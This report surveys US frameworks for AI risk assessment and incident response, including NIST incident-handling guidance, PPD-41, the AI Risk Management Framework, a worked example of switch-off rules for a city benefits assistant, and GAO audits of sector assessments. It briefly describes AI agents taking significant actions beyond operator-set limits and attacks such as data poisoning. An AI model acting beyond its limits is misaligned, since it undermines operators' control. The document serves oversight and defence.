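# Risk assessment and emergency response for deployed AI systems: frameworks, incident plans and coordination between agencies

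## Incident response before AI had plans of its own (to 2022)

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which the use, failure or compromise of an AI system causes harm or an immediate risk of harm. The system may be a chatbot, a driverless car or a program that sorts benefit claims. The developer, which builds the underlying model, and the deployer, which puts the system to use, usually share responsibility for the system. Government agencies become involved when the harm spreads or when a law requires someone to report the incident to them.

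Risk assessment means listing what could go wrong with a system before any harm occurs, estimating how likely and how bad each failure would be, and deciding whether to use the system and with what safeguards. Incident response begins once something has gone wrong or is about to. Staff detect the event, limit the damage, look for the cause, restore service and notify whoever needs to know. Emergency coordination is needed when one organisation cannot cope alone, either because many victims need help at once or because the remedy takes powers that only governments have, such as criminal investigation. In practice these overlap. A team that never assessed a system's risks will not know which warning signs to collect, and an incident in one company's software can turn into a national problem within hours.

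The United States had routines for assessing risks, responding to incidents and coordinating agencies in computer security well before it had any for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards and guidance, did not publish its AI Risk Management Framework until 2023. Until then, an organisation whose AI system failed could use the computer security handbooks, and people who later wrote AI incident plans started from them.

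### The response lifecycle

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance on incident response to a 1991 publication, which was followed in 2004 by the first edition of Special Publication 800-61. The guidance was originally meant to help organisations set up their first teams for handling security incidents.

The second revision of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in August 2012, defines an incident as a breach, or an imminent breach, of an organisation's security policies, acceptable-use rules or standard security practice. It does not cover crashes caused by power failures or floods. The guide divides incident response into a cycle of four phases that many security staff still learn.

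Preparation means writing a policy and a plan, choosing and training a team, and deciding in advance who talks to the police, the press and outside vendors. It also includes ordinary prevention, since a badly secured network can produce more incidents than any team can handle. NIST acknowledged that measures based on risk assessment reduce the number of incidents but don't prevent them all.

Detection and analysis consists largely of sorting. An organisation may log millions of possible signs of trouble in a day, so software filters them first and people examine what is left. They then rank confirmed incidents by their effect on the organisation's functions, their effect on its information, and the time and resources that recovery will take.

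In the third phase, the team contains the incident, for instance by disconnecting an infected machine from the network, then eradicates the cause and restores the systems. NIST says responders often return to detection during this phase to check whether the malware they are removing from one machine has reached others. In the last phase, post-incident activity, the team meets to discuss lessons learned and reports on the cause, the cost and the steps that would prevent a repeat. It uses these findings in its preparation for future incidents.

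Revision 3 dropped this cycle as the organising scheme. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, explain that the old model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and when a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the next incident may arrive before the lessons meeting for the last one. They therefore rebuilt the guidance on the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk:

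- Govern: set the strategy, the policy and the responsibilities.
- Identify: understand the current risks, and collect improvements.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on a confirmed incident.
- Recover: restore what the incident damaged.

The old phases map fairly easily onto these functions. Preparation becomes Govern, Identify and Protect, which now count as everyday risk management that also supports response. Detection and analysis becomes Detect, while containment, eradication and recovery become Respond and Recover. Improvement, a category within Identify, replaces the post-incident stage. It takes in lessons from every function at any time, so a team can pass on what it has learned while the incident is still under way.

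Nelson and colleagues judged that technical procedures change too often and vary too much for one static document, so Revision 3 leaves most of them out and refers readers to online resources and to playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures for particular scenarios. A small organisation that wants to know what to do first will find less in Revision 3 than in its predecessor. However, NIST lets organisations keep whichever lifecycle suits them, and the four phases remain in wide use.

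The 2025 text was written with ordinary software in mind, but two of its recommendations matter a good deal for AI. First, the incident policy should name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down technology, though senior leaders may keep that decision for themselves when a critical service is at stake. Second, when an outside provider shares the work of response, Nelson and colleagues want the contract to specify what information flows between the parties and whether the provider may act alone, for example by deactivating a service at once to contain an incident.

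### Who leads when the victim cannot cope

On 26 July 2016 President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 41, which divides the federal response to a cyber incident among agencies. In a speech quoted in MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*, his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said the directive was meant to help companies and citizens, who too often had to ask, "In the wake of an attack, who do I call for help?"

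The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, the data on them or the infrastructure they control. An incident is *significant* if it will probably do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. For significant incidents, the directive names a lead agency for each of three concurrent lines of effort.

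The Department of Justice handles threat response through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and a joint investigative task force, which collect evidence, work out who is responsible and look for ways to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security handles asset response, which means giving the victim technical help and warning others with the same weakness. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defence, now does this work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence handles intelligence support, which means combining what the agencies know about the threat and identifying gaps in that knowledge.

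Suppose ransomware locks the records of a large hospital chain. FBI agents preserve the evidence and trace the gang. CISA helps the hospitals rebuild their systems and warns other hospitals that run the same software, while intelligence analysts check whether a foreign state is behind the gang. The hospitals themselves deal with their patients, insurers and regulators. The directive makes this last task a fourth line of effort when the victim is a federal agency, but the government mostly leaves it to private victims and keeps itself informed.

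Two bodies sit above the lead agencies. The Cyber Response Group settles policy at the White House. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* identifies its chair as the president's cybersecurity coordinator or an equivalent successor. The government forms a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to handle operations for a particular incident. Senior White House committees or the Cyber Response Group can order one, and two or more participating agencies can request one. The government must also form one when a significant incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. Each agency in the coordination group keeps its own authority and control of its own people.

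The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, sets out how to carry out the directive. It uses a six-level severity scale so that officials in different departments rate incidents the same way. The wording below follows CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, and the consequences come from its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024).

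| Level | Colour | Meaning | Consequence under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | None |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | None |
| 2 | Yellow | May affect one of these | The plan starts to apply, in part |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Counts as a significant cyber incident; agencies may form a coordination group |
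| 4 | Red | Likely to have a significant effect | As level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives | As level 3 |

CISA's scoring system adds a blue level between white and green for minor events. A civilian federal agency must notify CISA within one hour after its central security team identifies an incident that may have compromised a system. CISA commits to reply within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. Its analysts base the rating on eight attributes, including the loss of function, the loss of data, the location of the observed activity in the network, and the type of actor. CISA suggests labelling an incident "major" if it is rated orange or higher, but the agency makes the decision. If it decides the incident is major, it must tell Congress within seven days.

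The scale may not distinguish well between incidents. *Categorizing and Assessing Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, the University of Maryland's security studies centre, objected that the directive drew no important distinctions between types of incident and supplied no standard method for ranking them from 0 to 5. In the 2024 draft, CISA partly concedes this by calling the scale a qualitative baseline for discussion. Under the draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group set the level by consensus, and the National Security Council decides when they disagree. That is a workable way for officials who already have the facts to settle an argument, but it is less help to an outside company trying to guess, in the first hour, whether its incident is yellow or orange.

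The draft also sets out the sequence of a national response. In the detection phase, agencies determine the incident's scope and severity and decide whether they need a coordination group. In the response phase, they agree on priorities, publish advice on mitigation, pursue the perpetrators and set the conditions for ending the response. If money runs short, the Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident and open a special fund. The declaration lapses after 120 days unless the Secretary renews it. After an incident that required a coordination group, the chair of the Cyber Response Group has 30 days to report on how the group performed. The draft covers only what CISA calls the "cyber component" of an incident. If a cyberattack blacks out a city, other emergency plans cover the effects on residents.

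That update is still a draft, almost two years on. According to CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023), the agency was due to approve and publish the plan by the end of 2024. Instead, CISA (2024) released a draft for comment on 16 December 2024 and later moved the deadline for comments from January to 14 February 2025. CISA's web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, later listed the comment period as closed and the update as a draft. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, still described it as a draft after a run of outages in November 2026. No final version appears to have followed, so the 2016 plan remains the finished one. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, reports that the Trump administration also abolished the existing framework for critical infrastructure security in 2025, over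 the protests of experts and operators, and that Homeland Security proposed a replacement only in July 2026.

### Attack, misuse and malfunction

Most of this doctrine assumes that an outsider breaks in, the system can no longer be trusted, and technicians find and fix the vulnerability. Revision 3 gives seven examples of an incident, and in all of them the actor is an attacker. Revision 2 sorts incidents mainly by the route of attack, such as email, the web or a removable drive.

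Incident response frameworks also covered some incidents without an outside attacker. In 2012, NIST included "improper usage" by authorised users, such as exposing sensitive files through a file-sharing service. The directive's definition of a cyber incident does not mention an attacker, and its preamble lists malfunction and human error among the dangers to networks. In November 2026, a technical failure led the Federal Aviation Administration to halt flights nationwide. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said no cyberattack was behind the halt. An event like that could count as a cyber incident under the directive, and CISA could help the victim, but the FBI's whole line of effort would not apply because there would be no attacker to pursue.

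With AI, such exceptions make up much of the field. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation to a NIST workshop in May 2026, separated incidents in which AI is the object of an attack from those in which it is the source of the harm. The second group contains two rather different things, so it helps to work with three kinds:

- An **attack** on an AI system is an incident in which someone compromises the system, for example by poisoning the data from which it learns.
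- **Misuse** is an incident in which a person causes harm with a system that works as intended. In one of the NIST examples, a state opens several accounts with an AI provider and uses them to run hacking operations.
- A **malfunction** is an incident in which the system causes harm through its own error or unintended behaviour, with no attacker. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions belongs here.

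In October 2026, federal guidance added the control incident, in which an AI agent takes a significant action that no one told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set.

The two NIST groups also differ in when an incident begins. For attacks, Raunak and Cihon borrowed a CISA definition under which an incident can begin when the system is in imminent danger. For misuse and malfunction, their working definition requires that harm has already occurred, which would leave out a dangerous error that someone catches in time.

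Attacks fit the old doctrine best, because there is an intruder for the FBI to trace and a compromised system for CISA's experts to examine. Recovery is harder. An organisation that finds poisoned data may have to retrain its model, and one whose model a thief has copied cannot make it secret again. The federal reporting form has a category for the second case, "not recoverable", which CISA illustrates with sensitive data stolen and posted publicly.

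When an attacker misuses AI, the incident involves both the target and the AI provider. Nelson points out that AI can serve an attacker as a deceiver, writing more convincing fraudulent emails, or as a "force-multiplier" that carries out a campaign by itself. The use of AI as a deceiver falls outside the working definition that NIST shares with CISA. This hardly matters to the company that receives the emails, which can follow the ordinary steps for a security incident. The gap is at the AI provider, because nobody has broken into its systems, its customer has logged in with a valid account, and it has no relationship with the victims. Yet the provider may be the only party able to see the whole campaign and to stop it by closing the accounts.

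The doctrine is hardest to apply to malfunctions, as a hypothetical case used again in later sections illustrates. A city runs an online assistant that tells residents whether they qualify for benefits, built on a language model the city buys from an outside developer.

If the assistant started telling eligible people that they do not qualify, security monitoring would find nothing, since there would be no break-in and the service would be running normally. An official filling in CISA's notification form could truthfully report no impact on services and no known loss of data. A lawyer might still classify the event as an incident under the federal definition, which includes violations of law, but the response steps that follow would be of little use because they are designed for finding an attack route and signs of compromise. The severity scale would be more useful. Its levels depend on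 harm to things such as civil liberties and public confidence, whatever the cause, so a wrongful refusal of benefits to thousands of people could register on it. But it would be difficult to get anyone to notice and report the event. The first evidence would probably come from residents who complain or caseworkers who see a pattern, and neither group normally reports to a security team.

Eradication is harder still. Technicians who remove malware or correct a faulty line of code can usually check that the fault has gone. A language model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, and a wrong answer seldom comes from a single place among them. The developer can train the model further, filter its output or change its instructions, but any of these may alter other answers too, so someone has to retest the whole system before it returns to service. Restoring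 a backup of the same model also restores the flaw, and an older version helps only if it did not have the flaw.

Ordinary software is also harder to patch than the doctrine implies. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that hurried updates with too little testing caused outages like those of November 2026. The difference between patching software and correcting an AI model is one of degree, but it is large for the city, because its staff cannot retrain a model that belongs to someone else. They can rewrite the assistant's instructions, narrow the questions it may answer, ask the developer for another version, or switch it off and send residents back to human caseworkers. Only switching it off is sure to stop the wrong answers, and that requires someone with the authority to do it and caseworkers who are still there. The older advice to decide beforehand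 who may shut a system down, and to write into the contract what the supplier must disclose and do, therefore applies almost unchanged.

NIST had not settled how much of the old guidance would still apply. Raunak and Cihon asked their workshop whether AI incidents were any different and whether the existing guidance was sufficient. They proposed updating the cybersecurity practices to cover attacks on AI and writing separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety. A city assistant that wrongly turns away people entitled to help would barely fall within that scope, if at all.

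## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its use (2023–2026)

The city's benefits assistant is well within the scope of an older NIST document, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework, which Congress called for in a 2020 act, covers harm from AI to individuals, groups and society, whether or not an attacker was involved. It is voluntary, and organisations of any size and in any sector may use it.

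NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, so a frequent small harm can outrank a rare large one.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and splits them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a condition the organisation should reach, such as having a way to inventory its AI systems. The numbering follows this hierarchy, so Manage 2.4 is the fourth subcategory in the second category of Manage. A companion website, the Playbook, lists suggested actions for reaching each condition.

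The Govern function (19 subcategories) applies to the whole organisation. Under it, leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff know their roles, and the organisation has worked out how to retire a system safely. The other three functions apply to particular systems.

Under Map (18 subcategories), a team writes down what a system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what it cannot be relied on to know and which parts come from outside suppliers. The team also estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on people, good or bad. The team should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

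The Measure function (22 subcategories) mostly involves testing AI systems for reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and other qualities, both before launch and regularly afterwards. NIST wants teams to record risks they cannot measure as well as those they can, and to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results.

In the Manage function (13 subcategories), the organisation acts on its findings. It can mitigate a risk, transfer it (for example, to an insurer), avoid it or accept it. It also monitors the running system and prepares for failure.

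Most users would begin with Govern and then move to Map, but NIST lets them perform the functions in any order and expects them to repeat the process.

### The parts that deal with incidents

The AI framework addresses incidents under its Govern and Manage functions, mostly in six subcategories. Unlike the Cybersecurity Framework, it has no separate functions for response and recovery.

| Subcategory | What the organisation should have | What it has to settle for itself |
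|---|---|---|
| Govern 4.3 | Practices that make testing, the identification of incidents and information sharing possible | What counts as an incident, whom to tell and how soon |
| Govern 6.2 | Contingency processes for failures or incidents in high-risk data or AI systems from third parties | Which systems are high-risk, and how long a fallback must last |
| Manage 2.3 | Procedures for responding to, and recovering from, a risk nobody knew about before | Who declares that a new risk exists, and how fast staff must act |
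| Manage 2.4 | Ways to override, disconnect or switch off a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use, with responsibilities assigned | How far results may stray first, and who has the authority |
| Manage 4.1 | A working plan for monitoring after launch, including user input, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery and decommissioning | What to monitor, how often, and which reading calls for action |
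| Manage 4.3 | Communication of incidents and errors to those involved, including affected communities, and documented tracking, response and recovery | The deadline, the amount of detail, and which errors are too small to mention |

None of the six subcategories contains a number or a time limit, but they differ in what they require. Govern 4.3 and 6.2 require only that practices and processes "are in place". Manage 2.3 requires staff to follow the procedures, and Manage 2.4 requires the organisation to have applied its mechanisms and made sure that people understand their responsibilities. On a strict reading, an organisation would fail Manage 2.4 if nobody on the night shift knew about its shutdown procedure.

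Manage 4.3 goes further than ordinary security practice by extending communication to the communities that an error affects, so the city would have to tell claimants as well as its supplier. Manage 4.3 does not mention regulators, and the "information sharing" in Govern 4.3 need not involve a government either, since a company could satisfy it by sharing information with its competitors. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal notification to a designated authority.

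The Playbook fills some of the gaps. NIST's *Manage*, the chapter on the fourth function, describes five situations in which an organisation may need to bypass or switch off a system:

- the system has reached the end of its life;
- its risks exceed the organisation's tolerance thresholds;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
- the feasible mitigations do not meet laws, norms or standards;
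- monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

The third matters a good deal for the city because it cannot retrain a model it does not own, and NIST treats being unable to fix a fault as a reason in itself to stop using the system. NIST suggests preserving material after a shutdown for forensic, regulatory and legal review, looking for the root cause, and setting criteria that a corrected system must meet before it returns to use. It also suggests keeping a database of errors, near-misses (dangerous errors that someone catches in time) and incidents, recording the date, number of reports, severity and response.

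For third-party systems, NIST proposes having redundancy for vital functions and checking that the incident response plan covers outside suppliers. It also names places where an organisation might share what it learns, including the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

These suggestions are fairly general. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, compiled the Manage chapter's "actionable instructions", and the one for Manage 2.4 is to apply protocols, resources and metrics to decisions about bypassing or deactivating a system. An engineer would still need to know which metric to use and what value would justify either step.

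### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. On 26 July 2024, NIST published one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. This profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework and is usually called by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. It describes 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), leaks of private data and help with weapons, and suggests actions under some of the framework's subcategories.

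A public working group helped NIST write the Profile, and incident disclosure was one of the group's four subjects. The Profile therefore defines an AI incident, which the Core's tables do not. Under the definition NIST adopted, an incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, property, communities, the environment, the running of critical infrastructure, or legally protected rights. This is narrower than the definition used so far, since an immediate risk of harm does not qualify. However, NIST says that incidents can build up, so several hundred wrong answers about benefits could count as one incident even if no single answer looked serious.

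NIST observed in 2024 that there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents. This was about right for most AI failures at the time but slightly too broad, because in the same document it told organisations to follow existing reporting rules for health data breaches and automated vehicle crashes. Public incident databases existed, but each chose its cases ad hoc, and some chose them by the amount of media coverage. They could all easily miss a fault that quietly discouraged poor families from claiming benefits.

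NIST suggests that organisations make reports comparable by agreeing on a minimum set of fields: a system identifier, a title, the reporter, the system or source, the data reported, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The list has no separate field for the cause or for whether the system is still running, which a neighbouring city with the same assistant would most want to know.

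The Profile's advice on suppliers is more practical. NIST recommends that an organisation have an incident response plan for third-party generative AI, decide who owns each part of the response, and regularly rehearse the plan and then revise it. The organisation's contracts should assign liability for incidents and set response times, and it should ask suppliers to disclose serious incidents. NIST adds that the fallback may be manual processing, which for the city means using caseworkers.

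An organisation should write specific criteria for deactivating an AI system and review them regularly. When an incident meets those criteria, staff should escalate it to whoever manages risk and tell users the reason, the workaround and whom to contact. This goes well beyond Manage 2.4 because an organisation that follows it has to put its threshold for deactivation in writing, although NIST still does not supply that threshold.

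NIST also limited the Profile to risks for which there was evidence in 2024 and set aside what it called "speculative risks" of more advanced systems. That was a reasonable way to keep the document short, but as a result the Profile contains little about AI agents that act beyond their instructions.

### Assessing the benefits assistant

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 residents a week ask the assistant whether they qualify for help with food or rent, and 800 of them qualify. The assistant only gives advice, and caseworkers make the formal decisions.

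The city starts with Map. Its team lists the ways the assistant could hurt people and rates each for likelihood and severity on a red-amber-green scale, a method NIST mentions in the Playbook. For likelihood, green means less than once a year, amber means a few times a year, and red means most weeks. For severity, green means inconvenience, amber means a loss the city can put right quickly, and red means lost income or a violated right.

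| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eligible resident hears "no" and gives up | Red | Red | Weekly test; caseworkers recheck a sample of refusals |
| Wrong refusals fall mainly on one group, such as Spanish speakers | Amber | Red | The same test, run separately in each main language |
| An ineligible resident hears "yes" and applies in vain | Red | Green | Count of rejected applications that began with the assistant |
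| The assistant reveals another resident's details | Green | Red | Automatic scan of its answers; complaints |
| The service goes down | Amber | Green | Uptime monitor |

Whether the project goes ahead depends on the first row. If the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of eligible residents, that is eight people a week, and if half of them never ask again, four households a week lose money they were owed. Whether the city should stop there, as some would, depends on the alternative, so the team gives caseworkers the same questions and finds that they also get about 1% wrong, while residents wait three weeks to see them. On those figures the assistant is worth having, though it would not be if caseworkers made almost no mistakes and had no queue. NIST lists human baselines among the difficulties of measuring AI risk because people and machines do the work differently, but without one the city cannot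 tell whether switching the assistant off would help anybody.

The next step is measurement. Caseworkers build a bank of several thousand imaginary households, all eligible under current rules. Every week, and whenever the developer changes the model, staff draw 200 at random, put each household's questions to the assistant and count the wrong refusals.

At an error rate of 1% they should expect two. Chance will sometimes produce more, so the city needs a limit high enough to avoid constant false alarms and low enough to catch a real decline. Suppose it chooses six. If households fail independently of one another, the binomial formula gives these odds of reaching the limit:

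| True rate of wrong refusals | Eligible residents wrongly refused per week | Chance that a weekly test finds six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 1.6% |
| 3% | 24 | 56% |
| 5% | 40 | 94% |

An assistant working normally would trigger the limit about once in 60 weeks. One with a 5% error rate would almost certainly trigger it at the next test. At 3%, it would have roughly an even chance of passing any one week's test and a 20% chance of passing two in a row, and it would wrongly refuse 24 people each week. A limit of five would catch the decline sooner but cause more unnecessary shutdowns. An engineer can calculate these odds, but the choice between late detection and unnecessary shutdowns affects residents, and under Govern 2.3 the city's senior managers are responsible for making it.

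The independence assumption is the weak point. An assistant that misread one rule, such as the rule on widows' pensions, might refuse every widow and hardly anyone else. Few of the 200 test households would include a widow, so the total could look normal. The city therefore needs a second trigger based on what caseworkers and residents notice. NIST warns that risks measured in a controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use.

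The resulting switch-off rule could read as follows.

> The duty manager for benefits switches the assistant off within one hour, without asking for approval, if any of the following happens: (1) the assistant wrongly refuses six or more of 200 test households, in any language; (2) caseworkers confirm five wrong refusals with the same cause within seven days; (3) the assistant shows a resident another person's details, even once; or (4) staff miss the weekly test two weeks running. Staff save the logs, the instructions and the model version before anyone changes them. The assistant goes back into service when it makes no more than three errors in each of two new sets of 200 test households and the deputy director for benefits has signed off.

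The fourth trigger covers the common case where the person who ran the tests leaves and nobody takes over. The conditions for returning the assistant to use are stricter than the limit for stopping it, to keep a half-repaired assistant out of use. An assistant with a true error rate of 3% would pass both tests only about one time in 50.

Nearly everything in the rule has a basis in the framework. Manage 2.4 covers the power to switch the system off, Measure 2.4 covers the monitoring, and the Playbook covers the saved evidence and the test for returning the system to use. The city itself chose the hour, the six errors and the duty manager. Another city could reasonably choose a day, 12 errors and a committee, and have an equal claim to be following the framework.

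### Adoption on paper and in practice

It is hard to establish how many companies use the framework because none has to register as a user or submit its work to NIST for inspection. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page directs readers to examples of organisations that build on it, but these don't show how common such organisations are.

Even with a well-drawn sample, a survey that only asked companies whether they used the framework would not show how much they used it. In the Playbook, NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. A firm that once copied the four function names into a policy and a firm that tests its systems every week could both truthfully answer yes. Better evidence of use would be an up-to-date inventory, an error log that includes near-misses, written criteria for deactivation, notes from a rehearsal, or the record of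 a system that was switched off. Self-reported adoption rates cannot replace this evidence, so the extent of real use remains unknown.

The framework is open to criticism because it is voluntary, an outsider cannot measure whether a company has met it, and a company can produce most of the paperwork without making any system safer. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk, and that people can game or oversimplify the measures they have. It also accepts that the framework may not be ready to help organisations that cannot yet specify a tolerable level of risk.

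NIST defends its approach on the grounds that acceptable risk depends heavily on the use. An error rate that would be intolerable in a benefits office might not matter in a program that recommends films, so a single limit for both would not be useful. Applications also change quickly, and many effects are hard to foresee. Some industries already have their own definitions of harm and duties to report it, which NIST tells organisations to follow. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive because it spreads limited staff over trivial problems.

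This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but a much weaker one against requiring each organisation to set its own threshold, with a named person and a deadline, and to show them to someone outside. NIST could have asked for that without specifying any numbers. The Profile suggests written deactivation criteria, which partly meets this need, but organisations don't have to follow the suggestion or show the criteria to anyone.

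State legislatures have given companies some legal incentive to follow NIST's framework. Under the Colorado AI Act, as the governor signed it in May 2024, a company accused of a violation could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured the problem through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework or a recognised equivalent. Colorado's legislators later postponed the act and reconsidered its terms, so the 2024 wording shows how they designed the defence but may not reflect what a company can rely on now. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a defendant that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

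Both laws reward companies for finding faults, which is sensible because a company that fears liability may otherwise prefer not to look. But they also turn optional advice into a legal test, which it was not designed to be. The Profile presents its actions as suggestions and states that not all of them apply to everyone, so it is unclear what substantial compliance would mean. Lawyers will probably argue from documents, which again favours firms with good paperwork. NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could be used similarly. It is voluntary, but according to the consultancy KPMG it may become a benchmark for regulators.

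### Revision and sector profiles

Since the two state laws refer to the latest version of the framework, a revision by NIST can change what a company in Texas has to show. NIST originally expected to hold a formal review by 2028, but politics brought a revision forward. According to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on its website, the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

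The most obvious target is Govern 3, a category on workforce diversity and inclusion. None of the six incident subcategories mentions any of the three subjects, so NIST could carry out the instruction without changing them. The effect on risk assessment could be larger, because a team with varied backgrounds might help a city realise beforehand that its assistant handles irregular wages or a second language badly.

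In 2026, NIST's website still described the revision as in progress, with an update of the Playbook to follow. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, created in 2017 and last updated on 30 September 2026, uses the government's new term for AI but still lists the framework under its old name. Organisations therefore have to work with version 1.0, almost four years after its release.

NIST's sector work is at an earlier stage. On 7 April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to guide operators towards specific risk management practices. The cybersecurity profile that KPMG described was a preliminary draft, intended for use alongside the AI framework and the Cybersecurity Framework. On 9 November NIST (2026) issued a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, focused on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. It should help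 organisations and their suppliers describe attacks in the same terms, but it will not help with problems that arise without an attack, as with the city's assistant.

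## How US agencies and infrastructure sectors assessed their AI (2023–2026)

NIST can only recommend that organisations assess their AI, but the White House can order federal agencies to do it. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to assess the riskier AI they used themselves, and to stop using any that did not meet minimum standards.

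### The infrastructure sectors

Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy and food, and nine agencies lead the government's work with them. The order required these agencies to send their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 90 days, by 29 January 2024, and to repeat them every year. CISA supplied a template and three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. These correspond roughly to misuse, attack and malfunction.

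The agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is a subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read them all for *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It identified six activities in federal guidance on risk and checked whether each assessment covered every element of each one.

| Activity | Assessments that covered it fully | The rest |
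|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 covered it in part |
| Identify how the sector uses AI, or might use it | 17 | None |
| Identify the risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 covered it in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | No assessment measured both likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 did not cover it |
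| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 covered it in part, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment gave the likelihood of the risks it described. An agency cannot rank its risks without likelihoods. Suppose a program that forecasts water demand fails ten times a year across the sector, costing $50,000 each time. Suppose also that an attacker takes over the AI controlling a treatment plant about once in 100 years, costing $20 million. Judged by impact alone, the attack looks 400 times as serious. With likelihood included, the forecasting failures cost an average of $500,000 a year and the attack $200,000. The agency might still deal with the attack first, because money is a poor measure of the harm from a contaminated water supply.

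This arithmetic depends on the second likelihood, which nobody knows well. If the attack happened once in 20 years, it would cost an average of $1 million a year and move to the top of the list. CISA officials told GAO that the sectors had little historical data on which to base estimates. That is a good reason for giving rough numbers but a weaker reason for omitting them, because even a wide range would have shown which decisions depended on a guess.

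The gap also made it harder to match safeguards to dangers. One assessment listed both attacks using AI and mitigation strategies, but did not match the strategies to the attacks. Another made the sensible proposal of kill switches for compromised AI systems, but a utility that can afford only a few needs to know which systems to fit first.

Much of the fault lay with the template, which most of the agencies followed. It left out likelihood, the level of risk, and how safeguards matched risks. The agencies also complained about the 90-day limit. CISA issued a better template in August 2024, with room for percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood.

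GAO recommended that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps and share the new guidance with all nine agencies, preferably before the second round of assessments in January 2025. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round was due, and DHS later told GAO that the government had paused a related directive on infrastructure security pending a policy review. GAO still lists the recommendation as open, and in February 2026 the estimated completion date was 31 March 2027.

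DHS drew on the first round of assessments in April 2024 to write safety guidelines for the companies that run infrastructure. But GAO's six activities describe what a document should contain, so even an assessment that fully addressed all six would not have shown that a power company had changed anything.

### Rules for the government's own AI

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its first set of rules in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memo numbered M-24-10. The rules applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to adopt a list of minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, and OMB encouraged them to add others from NIST's framework. An agency could request one extension of up to a year for a particular use that could not feasibly comply in time.

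The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) records 227 AI uses affecting rights or safety, of which 206 received extensions. EPIC had already criticized the agencies' preparations in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*.

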